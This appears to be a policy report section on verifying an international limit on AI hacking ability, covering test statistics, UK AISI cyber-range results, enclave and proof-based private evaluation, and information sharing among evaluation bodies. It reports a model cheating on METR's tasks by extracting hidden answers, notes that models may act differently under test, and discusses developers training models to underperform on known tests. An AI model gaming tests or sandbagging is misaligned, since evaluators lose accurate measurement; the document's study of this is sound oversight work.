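| 100 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |

Ten attempts can show that a model is over the limit, but they can never show that it is under the limit, because a model exactly at the limit would fail all ten 35% of the time.

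The inconclusive results in the middle column are a serious practical problem. A model with a true rate of 4% is well within the limit, but it has only a 31% chance of getting through 29 attempts without a success. A model with a true rate of 20%, double the limit, has only a 36% chance of reaching seven successes. For either model, 29 attempts would usually be inconclusive. With 100 attempts, the testers would clear the first model 63% of the time and catch the second 87% of the time. To get clear answers more often, the parties would have to pay for more attempts. They would also have to agree beforehand what happens after an inconclusive test.

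Lower limits are much more expensive to check. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 prompts. A benchmark of 313 prompts would detect no harmful answers 73.1% of the time, and testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that below 5%. A clause on biological weapons might well set a limit this low. Running 3,000 tests is affordable when each is a single question and answer. Simulated network attacks cost around $430 a run, the price implied by UK AISI's recent tests, so 3,000 runs would cost about $1.3 million per model.

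These calculations assume that the testers fix the number of attempts in advance and that the attempts are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to check tools that detect AI-written text, states both conditions. Without the first, a government could easily cheat. Suppose it knows that its model is exactly at the 10% limit, runs the 29 attempts, and starts again whenever the model succeeds. Each batch has a 4.7% chance of containing no success, so over twenty batches there is a 62% chance of at least one such batch. If the government reported only that batch, the model would appear to comply. Registering the test plan with the other parties beforehand would help prevent this, provided that they also saw every run. Testers who want to stop early when the answer looks obvious need a different statistical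 method.

Independence can fail without any bad intent. If a server fault weakened the model during 15 of the 29 attempts, only 14 were useful, and a model at the limit would fail all 14 about 23% of the time.

A clean result means that a model at or above the limit would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the model complies. That chance also depends on what else the parties know about the model, such as how well similar models have done.

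### Claude Mythos Preview and the 10% limit

UK AISI's main cyber test is close enough to the hypothetical clause that its results can be used to try out the thresholds. The test, "The Last Ones," simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps.

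Three successes in ten is 30%, or three times the limit in the clause. But a model with a true rate of 10% would do at least this well about 7% of the time, so the result would not establish a breach at the 5% standard. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 61%. Six successes in twenty attempts, the same proportion, would have been enough to establish a breach.

The following month, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. A model at the 10% limit would do that well in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten attempts, so this result would establish by any reasonable standard that the newer version was over the limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which would leave it in the same position as the first version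 of Mythos Preview.

As with Mythos 5.1, the accused state could still deny that there had been a general release. According to Epoch AI, the stronger version went to the participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

The two versions caused confusion even without a treaty. Some people argued in the spring that Mythos Preview was not notably better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that they relied partly on tests of the earlier version, and that they were right about that version. In a dispute between governments, each side could cite the version that suited it, so a finding would have to name the exact version.

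The increase from three successes to six does not by itself prove that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time, given nine successes in total. But UK AISI also had evidence from Cooling Tower, a simulation that no model had completed before and that the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

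The simulations are also easier than many real targets. They have no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off security alerts, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. This uncertainty would not help the accused state under the clause as worded, because the limit applies to a specified simulation, but it would matter a great deal if the clause referred to "corporate networks" in general. That is a good reason to name the test in the agreement, even though the test will become outdated.

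### When the model cheats

Two evaluators can also agree on everything a model did and still disagree about its score. In June, METR (2026), a research non-profit, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

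On that setup, METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
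|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

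The same problem could decide the outcome under the hypothetical clause. Suppose a model makes 29 attempts and never completes the 32 steps properly, but in seven attempts it reaches the target by exploiting a fault in the testers' own software. If those seven count as failures, the model has no successes in 29 attempts, which supports compliance. If they count as successes, it has seven successes, which supports a breach. If the testers discard them, it has no successes in 22 attempts, which supports neither, because a model at the limit would fail 22 times in a row about 10% of the time.

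Evaluators could reasonably count cheating as either a success or a failure. For a clause about hacking, finding and exploiting an unplanned weakness is close to the ability that worries governments. But the model never carried out the specified attack, and the weakness may reflect careless test software more than the model's ability. It is probably best to repair the fault, rerun the test and report the original attempts separately. *Best Practice* recommends ways to limit cheating, such as cutting internet access where the task does not need it and scanning the logs, but it gives no rule for scoring the cheating that evaluators find. The parties would have to choose a rule before testing, because afterwards each would know which rule favoured it.

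METR's report is also less independent than treaty evidence would be, because OpenAI had to review and approve the text before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential matters, and that METR changed none of its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on its private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

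### What more testers would add

One response to these doubts is to have several evaluation bodies test the same model, which would reduce the role of chance. Four bodies that each made 25 attempts would have 100 between them, enough to use the much narrower middle band in the table. None of the four could clear a model on its own, since even 25 straight failures would fall short of the 5% standard. The pooled figure would be meaningful only if all four used the same model version, budget and scoring rule.

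The agreement could instead require two bodies to reach the same result separately. If each made 29 attempts and had to record seven successes, the risk of a false accusation when a model is exactly at the limit would fall from 2.2% to about 0.05%. But more violations would go undetected. The two bodies would both catch a model with a true success rate of 20% only about 13% of the time. States that fear false accusations would probably prefer this rule, while states that fear a rival's secret progress would prefer to pool the attempts.

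Several testers would also catch some mistakes and biases that a single body might miss, such as a broken tool, a careless marker, or settings chosen to favour a domestic model. Splitting samples between chemical laboratories has a similar purpose. But the figure of 0.05% holds only if the two bodies make errors independently, and in AI testing they often would not.

In the first joint exercise, the institutes all used the same judge model. Without the human marking, they would have seen no disagreement to suggest that the judge was too lenient. In the hacking strand of the second exercise, the three testing institutes used the US body's version of Cybench, so a fault in it could have affected all their results in the same way. Evaluators who rely on one developer's account of its model can also share that developer's mistakes. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary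 use, which could mislead every tester at once.

Shared elicitation methods are probably the largest problem for a finding of compliance. UK AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. It reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the institute's six longest cyber tasks with this limit, and at all six without it. Ten institutes using the same limit could have agreed that GPT-5.5 was unreliable on the sixth task, when the limit was causing the failures.

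Shared methods make results easier to compare, so an agreement would need some. It could ask every tester to run the common test, then give at least one of them extra time, a larger budget and freedom to use its own software and techniques. If that tester got a much higher score, the parties would know that the common test had become too weak.

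## Testing a model without revealing it, and proving which model was tested

Evaluators usually test a closed model on its developer's computers, where the developer can read every question. They could avoid this by taking a copy of the weights, but few developers would hand over their most valuable asset. Even after a perfect test, a foreign government would need to know that customers get the same model the evaluators tested.

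Volkswagen installed software in some of its cars that recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure, and ran the emission controls properly only then. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an AI developer would not need such software. The developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it could give evaluators one version and customers another.

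### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem" in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. For instance, evaluators may want a version of the model without safeguards, while developers may want assurance that evaluators are using that version within agreed limits. The simplest way for developers to get that assurance is to read the evaluators' prompts.

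Evaluators have reasons to hide those prompts. If test questions end up in a model's training data, its later scores mean little. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous to release, and under an international agreement they could reveal what a government's experts know.

According to Bucknall and colleagues, current methods protect evaluators poorly. Some developers promise certain customers not to record their prompts, but it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this promise or could check it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one.

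Four tools could help with privacy, with the identity of the model, or with both:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the parties must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The weights, or any other file | A short fingerprint | The fingerprinting formula |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights and an encrypted test | The results both sides agreed to release | The chip maker and the software inside |
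| Attestation | Fingerprints of the software, model and test | A signed record linking them to a result | The chip maker's keys and whoever checks the signature |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, a prompt and the answer | Proof that the committed model gave that answer | The mathematics and the proof software |

### Fingerprinting the weights

A developer can make a cryptographic commitment to a model by running its weights file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one parameter produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that produces the same string. The developer publishes the string before the test. If a dispute arises later, an inspector with access to the file can recompute the string and compare it with the published one. This takes very little computation even for large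 models, because a computer only has to read the file once.

Evaluators can likewise publish a fingerprint of their test beforehand, so they can later prove that they did not change the questions after seeing the answers.

But a developer could fingerprint one model and run another. The parties need a way to check that the fingerprint matches the model that is running, and enclaves and proofs are two ways to do this.

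### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a signature from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

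The chip also fingerprints each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of fingerprints, which is called the attestation. Before sending anything, each user compares the list with the fingerprints of the software they expect, which they can rebuild from public source code if the publisher has made that possible. The attestation includes a random number that the user has just supplied, so the operator cannot present an old one. It also includes a key that the enclave has just created, which prevents the operator from showing a genuine attestation from one machine and collecting the user's data on another.

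Ordinary enclaves protect one user from the operator, whereas a model test involves two users who don't trust each other. Both can inspect the shared software, but the developer also brings secret code for running the model, and the evaluator may bring secret code for scoring it. Either program could be written to leak the other side's data. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. For example, a function that adds two arrays of numbers can go on the list because it cannot send anything out of the enclave.

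Users still have to trust the manufacturer, because the guarantees would fail if its keys leaked or it colluded with the cloud operator. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. Researchers have also found several kinds of attack on enclaves, although manufacturers can fix some flaws and users can refuse chips that lack the fix.

This is a bigger problem between states than between companies. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the chips in these designs, are all American, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification. They suggest research into scanning a finished chip to check that it matches its published design. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can choose which attestation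 to believe. But a single broken enclave would leak the model and the test. An American developer would also have to load its weights into a Chinese enclave to satisfy Beijing, and it would almost certainly refuse.

### What the pilots have tested

In 2024, staff from UK AISI and Anthropic tried out an enclave with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The software worked, but neither side had a real secret to protect.

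On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which two evaluators tested its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never run on any model. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

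Trask and colleagues are more cautious in their technical report. Google's code for running the model contained proprietary functions that the team could not replace in time, so the evaluators could not check all of the code against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators therefore still relied on the company under test for part of their protection. This may be acceptable between partners but would not be between rival governments.

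The model was also small enough to run on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold it. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of connected enclaves. They put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure they took from Nvidia and did not measure themselves. In practice, the staff time for legal agreements and code review was the larger burden. Charnock and colleagues add that the 2024 design required everyone to be online at once.

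Older enclaves without graphics chips are much slower. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in such an enclave on Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the difference came from using a general-purpose processor.

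ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes a partnership between the US evaluation body and OpenMined that NIST expects to inform voluntary standards. At least three members of the Network have therefore worked with the same software.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer runs the model on a prompt, then computes a proof that the committed weights produce the answer. The developer's software writes each step of the calculation as equations and combines them using random numbers that the developer cannot choose. If any step is false, the combined equations will almost certainly fail to balance. The verifier checks the proof without having the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing except that the statement is true, it is a zero-knowledge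 proof.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed packaging zero-knowledge proofs as certificates of a model's test results. Such proofs have been slow to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. That paper's own method commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but the proof has to include some of the model's weights.

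Progress since then has been quick. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves that 4,096 tokens came from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

Sable also prevents a developer from generating ten answers and submitting the most harmless one with a valid proof, which matters for the hypothetical clause. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In Sable, the randomness comes from a seed that depends on a number the customer supplies, so the developer can prove only one answer.

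However, a proof requires exact arithmetic, and models normally run on rounded numbers whose last digits can vary with the software and with how many requests the chip handles at once. Solberg therefore converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, this version and the original ranked the same next token first 86.3% of the time. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam and a mathematics test. The developer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers for the proof to apply to the model they use.

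Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. A single simulated attack could exceed that number. At 4,096 tokens per proof, an attack with Mythos Preview's budget of 100 million tokens would take about 24,400 proofs. It would also occupy one chip for 26 days and cost around $1,560, even for a model of Qwen's size. Solberg recommends Sable only for open-weight models.

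Anthropic's FlashProve, from November 2026, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it has handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve's proofs are around 19 megabytes. By default, each proof checks a single token that follows at most 1,024 tokens of text, and FlashProve does not check random choices. Solberg's company built the competing system, but he acknowledges that FlashProve is better in some ways, including its smaller proofs and computer-checked mathematics.

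Neither system hides the test from the developer, who needs the prompt to run the model. Proofs can protect the developer's secrets and show which model answered, but evaluators who want to keep their questions private still need an enclave or a trusted go-between.

### Following one model through the clause

Under the clause on simulated network attacks, developers and evaluators would use these tools together. A developer would register its model's fingerprint with the other parties, and the evaluators would register a fingerprint of their simulated network, including the passwords and weak points they have hidden in it. The agreement specifies the network's general design, but the evaluators would keep the passwords and weak points secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to find them.

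Both sides then check an enclave's attestation and load the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The enclave recomputes the two fingerprints and stops if either is wrong. With its safeguards off, the model completes the attack in 4 out of 100 attempts, just low enough to support the claim that the true rate is below 10%. The enclave signs a record that links this result to the two fingerprints.

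No published pilot has run a simulated attack without revealing the model. Singapore and AVERI sent prompts and collected answers, whereas a simulated attack requires the model to operate software on many machines for hours. All of those machines would have to run inside enclaves, or the model's enclave would need an outside connection that neither side could use to leak secrets. The evaluators would also need full logs to check whether any success came from cheating, but Schnabl and colleagues' design releases only one overall result.

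Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, which Trask and colleagues describe as the host's only special privilege. A developer that hosted the test could use this to stop a run that was going badly and start again, so the parties would need a record of every start and a rule for counting the runs that the host cut short.

Once the model is on sale, its customers' requests could run in enclaves too. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave loads a model only if its fingerprint matches that of the audited model, and each answer comes with a signed record of the prompt, the model and the audit result. A foreign evaluator could open an ordinary account, ask harmless questions and check these records.

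If the developer secretly sent 1% of requests to another model, there would be just under a 5% chance that 299 randomly timed checks would all miss it. That holds only if the developer cannot recognise the evaluators' requests. It would be safer for every customer's software to check the records automatically and report any that were missing or wrong.

Developers may have commercial reasons to build some of this. Anthropic has published research on "confidential inference", in which servers must prove they are trustworthy before they can read customers' data. It also hopes to protect its model weights this way.

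Without enclaves, evaluators could pick answers at random after the test and ask the developer to prove that the tested model produced them. The developer could not produce a valid proof for an answer from another model. At Sable's price, proving 299 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each would cost about $19, so spot checks would be affordable long before proofs of a whole test. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a lighter alternative called SVIP, which turns a model's internal state into a signal that identifies the model behind an output.

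### When the weights match but the result is out of date

The 4% success rate applies to the model as evaluators set it up, and the developer can change a lot without altering the weights file. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights, and therefore the fingerprint, but a developer can instead store the changes in a small add-on file and leave the original unchanged. A new system prompt (instructions that the developer places before every conversation) might make the model plan more carefully or keep trying for longer. Adding a tool for running code may let a model carry out an attack that it could previously only describe. Safeguards are often separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, so removing one does not change the model's fingerprint.

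*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists hidden prompts and the amount of reasoning a model may do among the things that customers of closed models cannot currently verify. Song, an independent researcher, proposes proofs that would also cover these, but has demonstrated them mainly on small models.

The parties could fingerprint the whole configuration, including the system prompt, tools, safeguards and running limits. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* already tells evaluators to specify the configuration they tested.

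A fingerprint of the whole system would change constantly, though. Fixing a typo in the system prompt would break the match, as would removing a safeguard. If every change required a new test, a developer might have to wait weeks to block an attack that criminals were already using. An agreement could list in advance which changes need a full test, such as new weights or tools, and let developers update safeguards immediately as long as evaluators can try to attack the new version within a few days.

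Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely to save memory, which changes its fingerprint even though the model is meant to behave the same. Schnabl and colleagues let the enclave compress the model itself and certify that one version came from the other. They regard a test of the compressed version as a valid approximation, but on a general-knowledge exam it scored 51.4% in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. Part of the gap came from a shorter limit on text length. Underestimating a model is dangerous when checking a capability limit, because the compressed version could stay under 10% while the full one exceeded it. Evaluators should test the most capable version that the developer plans to offer.

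A fingerprint can't cover what customers add on their own computers. Customers can connect a model to hacking tools its developer has never seen, so the original test needs tools at least as good as those customers could easily find.

### How well evaluators are protected now

When Bucknall and colleagues wrote that existing methods neglected evaluators' privacy, the best example of an enclave test was the 2024 pilot, which still required the developer to disclose the model's architecture. The proof systems they reviewed, including South and colleagues' proposal, let the developer see the entire audit. The Gemini pilot is a real improvement, since evaluators risked using unpublished questions in it. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts. That claim is too strong, because the pilot relied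 on code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Most outside evaluators still have to rely on a developer's promise.

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest using a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but two rival governments would have to agree on whom to trust with both the model's weights and the test questions.

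Whether evaluators should have this much privacy is more debatable. Developers know their own models best and may improve a test if they can see it. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more information without watching them work. Their reply is probably right for a treaty, where a developer's advice on how to test its own model would be hard to trust.

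Keeping a test secret also makes it harder for others to judge whether it was any good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for the evaluators, but a state accused of a breach is unlikely to accept a result based on questions it has never seen. As a compromise, the evaluators could keep the test secret until the result was final and then show it to the accused state, which could check it against the fingerprint the evaluators registered at the start. The evaluators would then need a new test, because that state's developers would have seen the old one.

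## What evaluation bodies may share with each other

After a test, evaluators have to decide how much to tell the other parties. A report with every prompt, setting and log would be the easiest to check, but it could also reveal a company's plans or help a criminal carry out an attack.

### Four reasons to withhold information

Developers want to protect their trade secrets. Competitors can learn from an unreleased model's scores how far its developer has got, and full logs may reveal more, such as how the model works through a problem. Most evaluation bodies depend on developers' goodwill, so a body that shares such information too freely may be given less of it in future.

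For national security reasons, governments don't want rivals to learn what their companies' best models can do, and every additional recipient of that information makes a leak more likely. NDTV reported that the United States acted on the advice of its security agencies when it moved in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models.

Some test material is also dangerous in itself. A test on biological weapons may contain correct answers to questions about making them, and the record of a successful jailbreak shows how to repeat it. Elicitation methods carry a similar risk because they bring out abilities in a model that most users would never find.

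The fourth reason is contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. Test authors can add "canary strings", unique markers that help them detect this, but ISED, Canada's industry department, notes that it is hard to keep any public material out of training sets. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so holding back a few questions does not help much. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on blind datasets.

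Contamination usually inflates scores, but a developer would want its model to score low under the hypothetical clause on simulated network attacks. If the developer knew the test network in detail, it could train the model to fail on that network while leaving it able to attack others.

Some of these reasons last longer than others. Once a model is on sale, its developer loses less if others see the model's scores. A jailbreak stays dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness it exploits, and a test must stay secret for as long as evaluators want to use it.

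### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way for the British body and its American counterpart, then the US AI Safety Institute, to decide what to share with the rest of the Network. She chose these two because they were closest to the frontier developers and so had the most to share.

Her framework applies to information that would be useful to share in the first place, because it would help members agree about risks, trust one another or avoid duplicating work. The body that holds the information then answers two questions:

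1. Does it include sensitive or proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into more capable models or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are clearly no, the body should share by default. If either answer is yes, it should not share with the Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the body decides according to its own country's priorities.

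| Tier | Answers | What Thurnherr places there |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default ("No Brainers") | No to both | Lessons on running an institute; research agendas; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Judge case by case ("Gray Area") | At least one unclear, neither yes | Preliminary research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; test results for models already released |
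| Hold back, or share bilaterally ("High Trust") | Yes to at least one | Test results for unreleased models; access to those models; weights, private datasets and algorithms; reports of cyber incidents at developers |

An item's tier can depend on how detailed it is. Thurnherr would keep a full account of a break-in at a developer out of the Network, since thieves could use it to find the company's weaknesses, but she thinks members could perhaps share a less detailed version. She also expects splitting her broad categories into finer ones to settle many unclear cases.

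Neither question covers contamination. An evaluation body might own a private set of logic puzzles that poses no security risk. The set would pass both questions, but if ten institutes had it, it could easily leak. Thurnherr raises another drawback of sharing, a research "monoculture" in which institutes stop checking one another's methods. The joint tests of 2025, in which every institute used the same lenient judge model, show how that could happen.

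### Results from before release

Thurnherr's most restricted tier contains the results most needed to verify compliance with a rule on release. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March and evaluators finish testing it on 10 February. Under her framework, the evaluators would tell the wider Network nothing until March, when the results would move down to the case-by-case tier. By then a party might already have broken the rule. If the model were open-weight, thousands of people could have copied it, and no government could recover the copies.

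Sharing with a trusted ally would not solve this, because the party most in need of reassurance could well be a rival. China, for example, would gain little reassurance from knowing that the UK had seen an American result.

Thurnherr was writing about voluntary cooperation, where her caution makes sense. A developer might stop submitting models if it learned that an unreleased model's scores had gone to ten governments. Under a binding agreement, developers would at least know beforehand what evaluators would pass on. Much of the information would also need to stay secret for only a few weeks, since developers often publish their own test scores at launch. The main drawback would be that foreign governments would learn of a new model, and roughly how good it was at hacking, before its developer announced it.

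The parties could lower that cost by sharing in two stages, with a very short report before release and a fuller one afterwards.

### What has changed since Thurnherr wrote

Thurnherr did her research in 2024 and warned that the framework would need frequent adaptation. She noted possible changes in the two bodies' information advantage, their lack of power over companies, and the Network's structure and membership.

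The American body still has the best access, with agreements covering five major developers. Britain's access remains good, but the White House showed in September 2026 that it could interrupt that access. Other members now have their own sources. The EU AI Office can demand information by law, and Anthropic has promised to share its findings on new capabilities and risks with Australia's institute, much as it does with Japan's. If the British and American bodies withheld information, the Australian and Japanese institutes could still get some of it directly from Anthropic.

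The British and American bodies still have no power to compel developers, so they must be careful not to lose companies' trust. The EU AI Office can risk displeasing a developer, but it must obey EU confidentiality law.

The Network has kept its ten members, but the American one now promotes US interests there. MeriTalk reports that this body's renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Thurnherr's framework leaves the middle tier to "domestic priorities", so the American body would probably share less under it today than she had hoped.

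When Thurnherr wrote, no model had completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Some now can, and a detailed log of a successful attack could help a real attacker. Such logs therefore seem to belong in the most restricted tier, even after the model is on sale. Sharing only the number of successes does not pose the same danger.

### The Canadian guidance on selective disclosure

The Canadian institute favors more openness. Its July 2026 guidance, published by ISED, advises evaluators to be as transparent as they safely can. It says they should at a minimum state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and other limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It also advises them to consider withholding datasets with dangerous contents, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions whose release might contaminate future tests.

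How much evaluators should disclose depends on the reader, an approach the guidance calls "selective disclosure". The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted actors, such as governments and evaluation networks, can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need a full account of their models' weaknesses to fix them. When evaluators cannot release a dataset, they can describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with a few invented examples.

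To detect contamination, the institute proposes that independent bodies keep part of each dataset private. If a model does much better on the public part than on a comparable private part, it has probably trained on the public questions. The institute thinks a large share would have to stay private, but how much is still under debate.

The Canadian institute trusts the Network more than Thurnherr did. It lists the Network's members among those who could receive jailbreak methods over a secure connection, while Thurnherr wanted bodies to decide case by case whether to share detailed methods with them. Both approaches assume that evaluators share sensitive material with people they trust. An international agreement would entitle some parties to evidence that nobody would otherwise choose to show them, so its negotiators would have to define what a distrusted party may see.

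### Contracts and confidentiality law

An evaluation body can share only what its agreements with developers allow. The confidentiality terms of CAISI's agreements do not appear to be public, so other governments cannot easily tell what CAISI is allowed to share.

Australia has been more open, publishing the full text of its agreement with Anthropic. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) has no legal effect and contains no confidentiality terms. It provides for "technical exchanges" with Australia's institute and allows the two sides to make separate arrangements. A ministerial briefing compares the memorandum to a "head agreement" that may be followed by details of cooperation on AI safety.

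The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released that briefing under freedom-of-information law, in a 43-page set with many passages blacked out and several pages withheld entirely. A foreign developer might reasonably ask whether a journalist could obtain its test results in the same way. The parties would need to settle how their national disclosure laws apply to shared reports, or developers would assume that their results could be made public.

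According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the aims of the confidentiality rules in the EU's AI Act, everyone involved in applying the Act should respect the confidentiality of what they learn, to protect interests including trade secrets, national security and classified information. The recital concerns cooperation between EU authorities and the authorities of its member states, so the AI Office would need a clear legal basis before giving a confidential result to an evaluation body outside the EU, such as Singapore's.

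A critic writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) complains that the Act does not distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. Publication can help competitors copy a product, while a regulator has strict legal duties to keep the information confidential. Disclosure to another party to an agreement would fall between the two. The recipient could promise confidentiality, but it might have companies that would benefit from the information, and the developer could hardly sue a foreign government for leaking it.

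### Allies and intelligence channels

Governments have made their own arrangements for sharing sensitive information, mostly bilateral ones. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will regularly exchange information on frontier models' abilities and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will also improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The announcement does not commit either country to sharing its results on unreleased models.

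Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its secure systems and vetted staff make it a sensible way to send a warning about, for example, a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software. The five countries' interior and security ministers have also begun to discuss AI models. At a meeting in Sydney in August, they considered which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026).

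Five Eyes has serious drawbacks as a channel for verification. Six of the Network's ten members are outside it, namely the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Intelligence partners normally need the originating government's permission to pass a report on, so if Britain learned through this channel that an American model had failed a test, it might be unable to tell the other parties. An accusation against China based on Five Eyes reports would look like the work of an alliance, and China could not examine the evidence. Membership does not guarantee access either, since the American restrictions of June also applied to Britons and Australians.

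Ordinary bilateral agreements are more flexible. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Australia and Canada have agreed to exchange information on AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations. Australia has a similar agreement with Britain. Bilateral agreements can also include countries outside the Network. In November, British and Norwegian ministers committed to explore closer cooperation between UK AISI and its counterpart AI Norway, including exchanging knowledge about advanced models' abilities and risks. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* gives the two national cybersecurity agencies a role in this cooperation.

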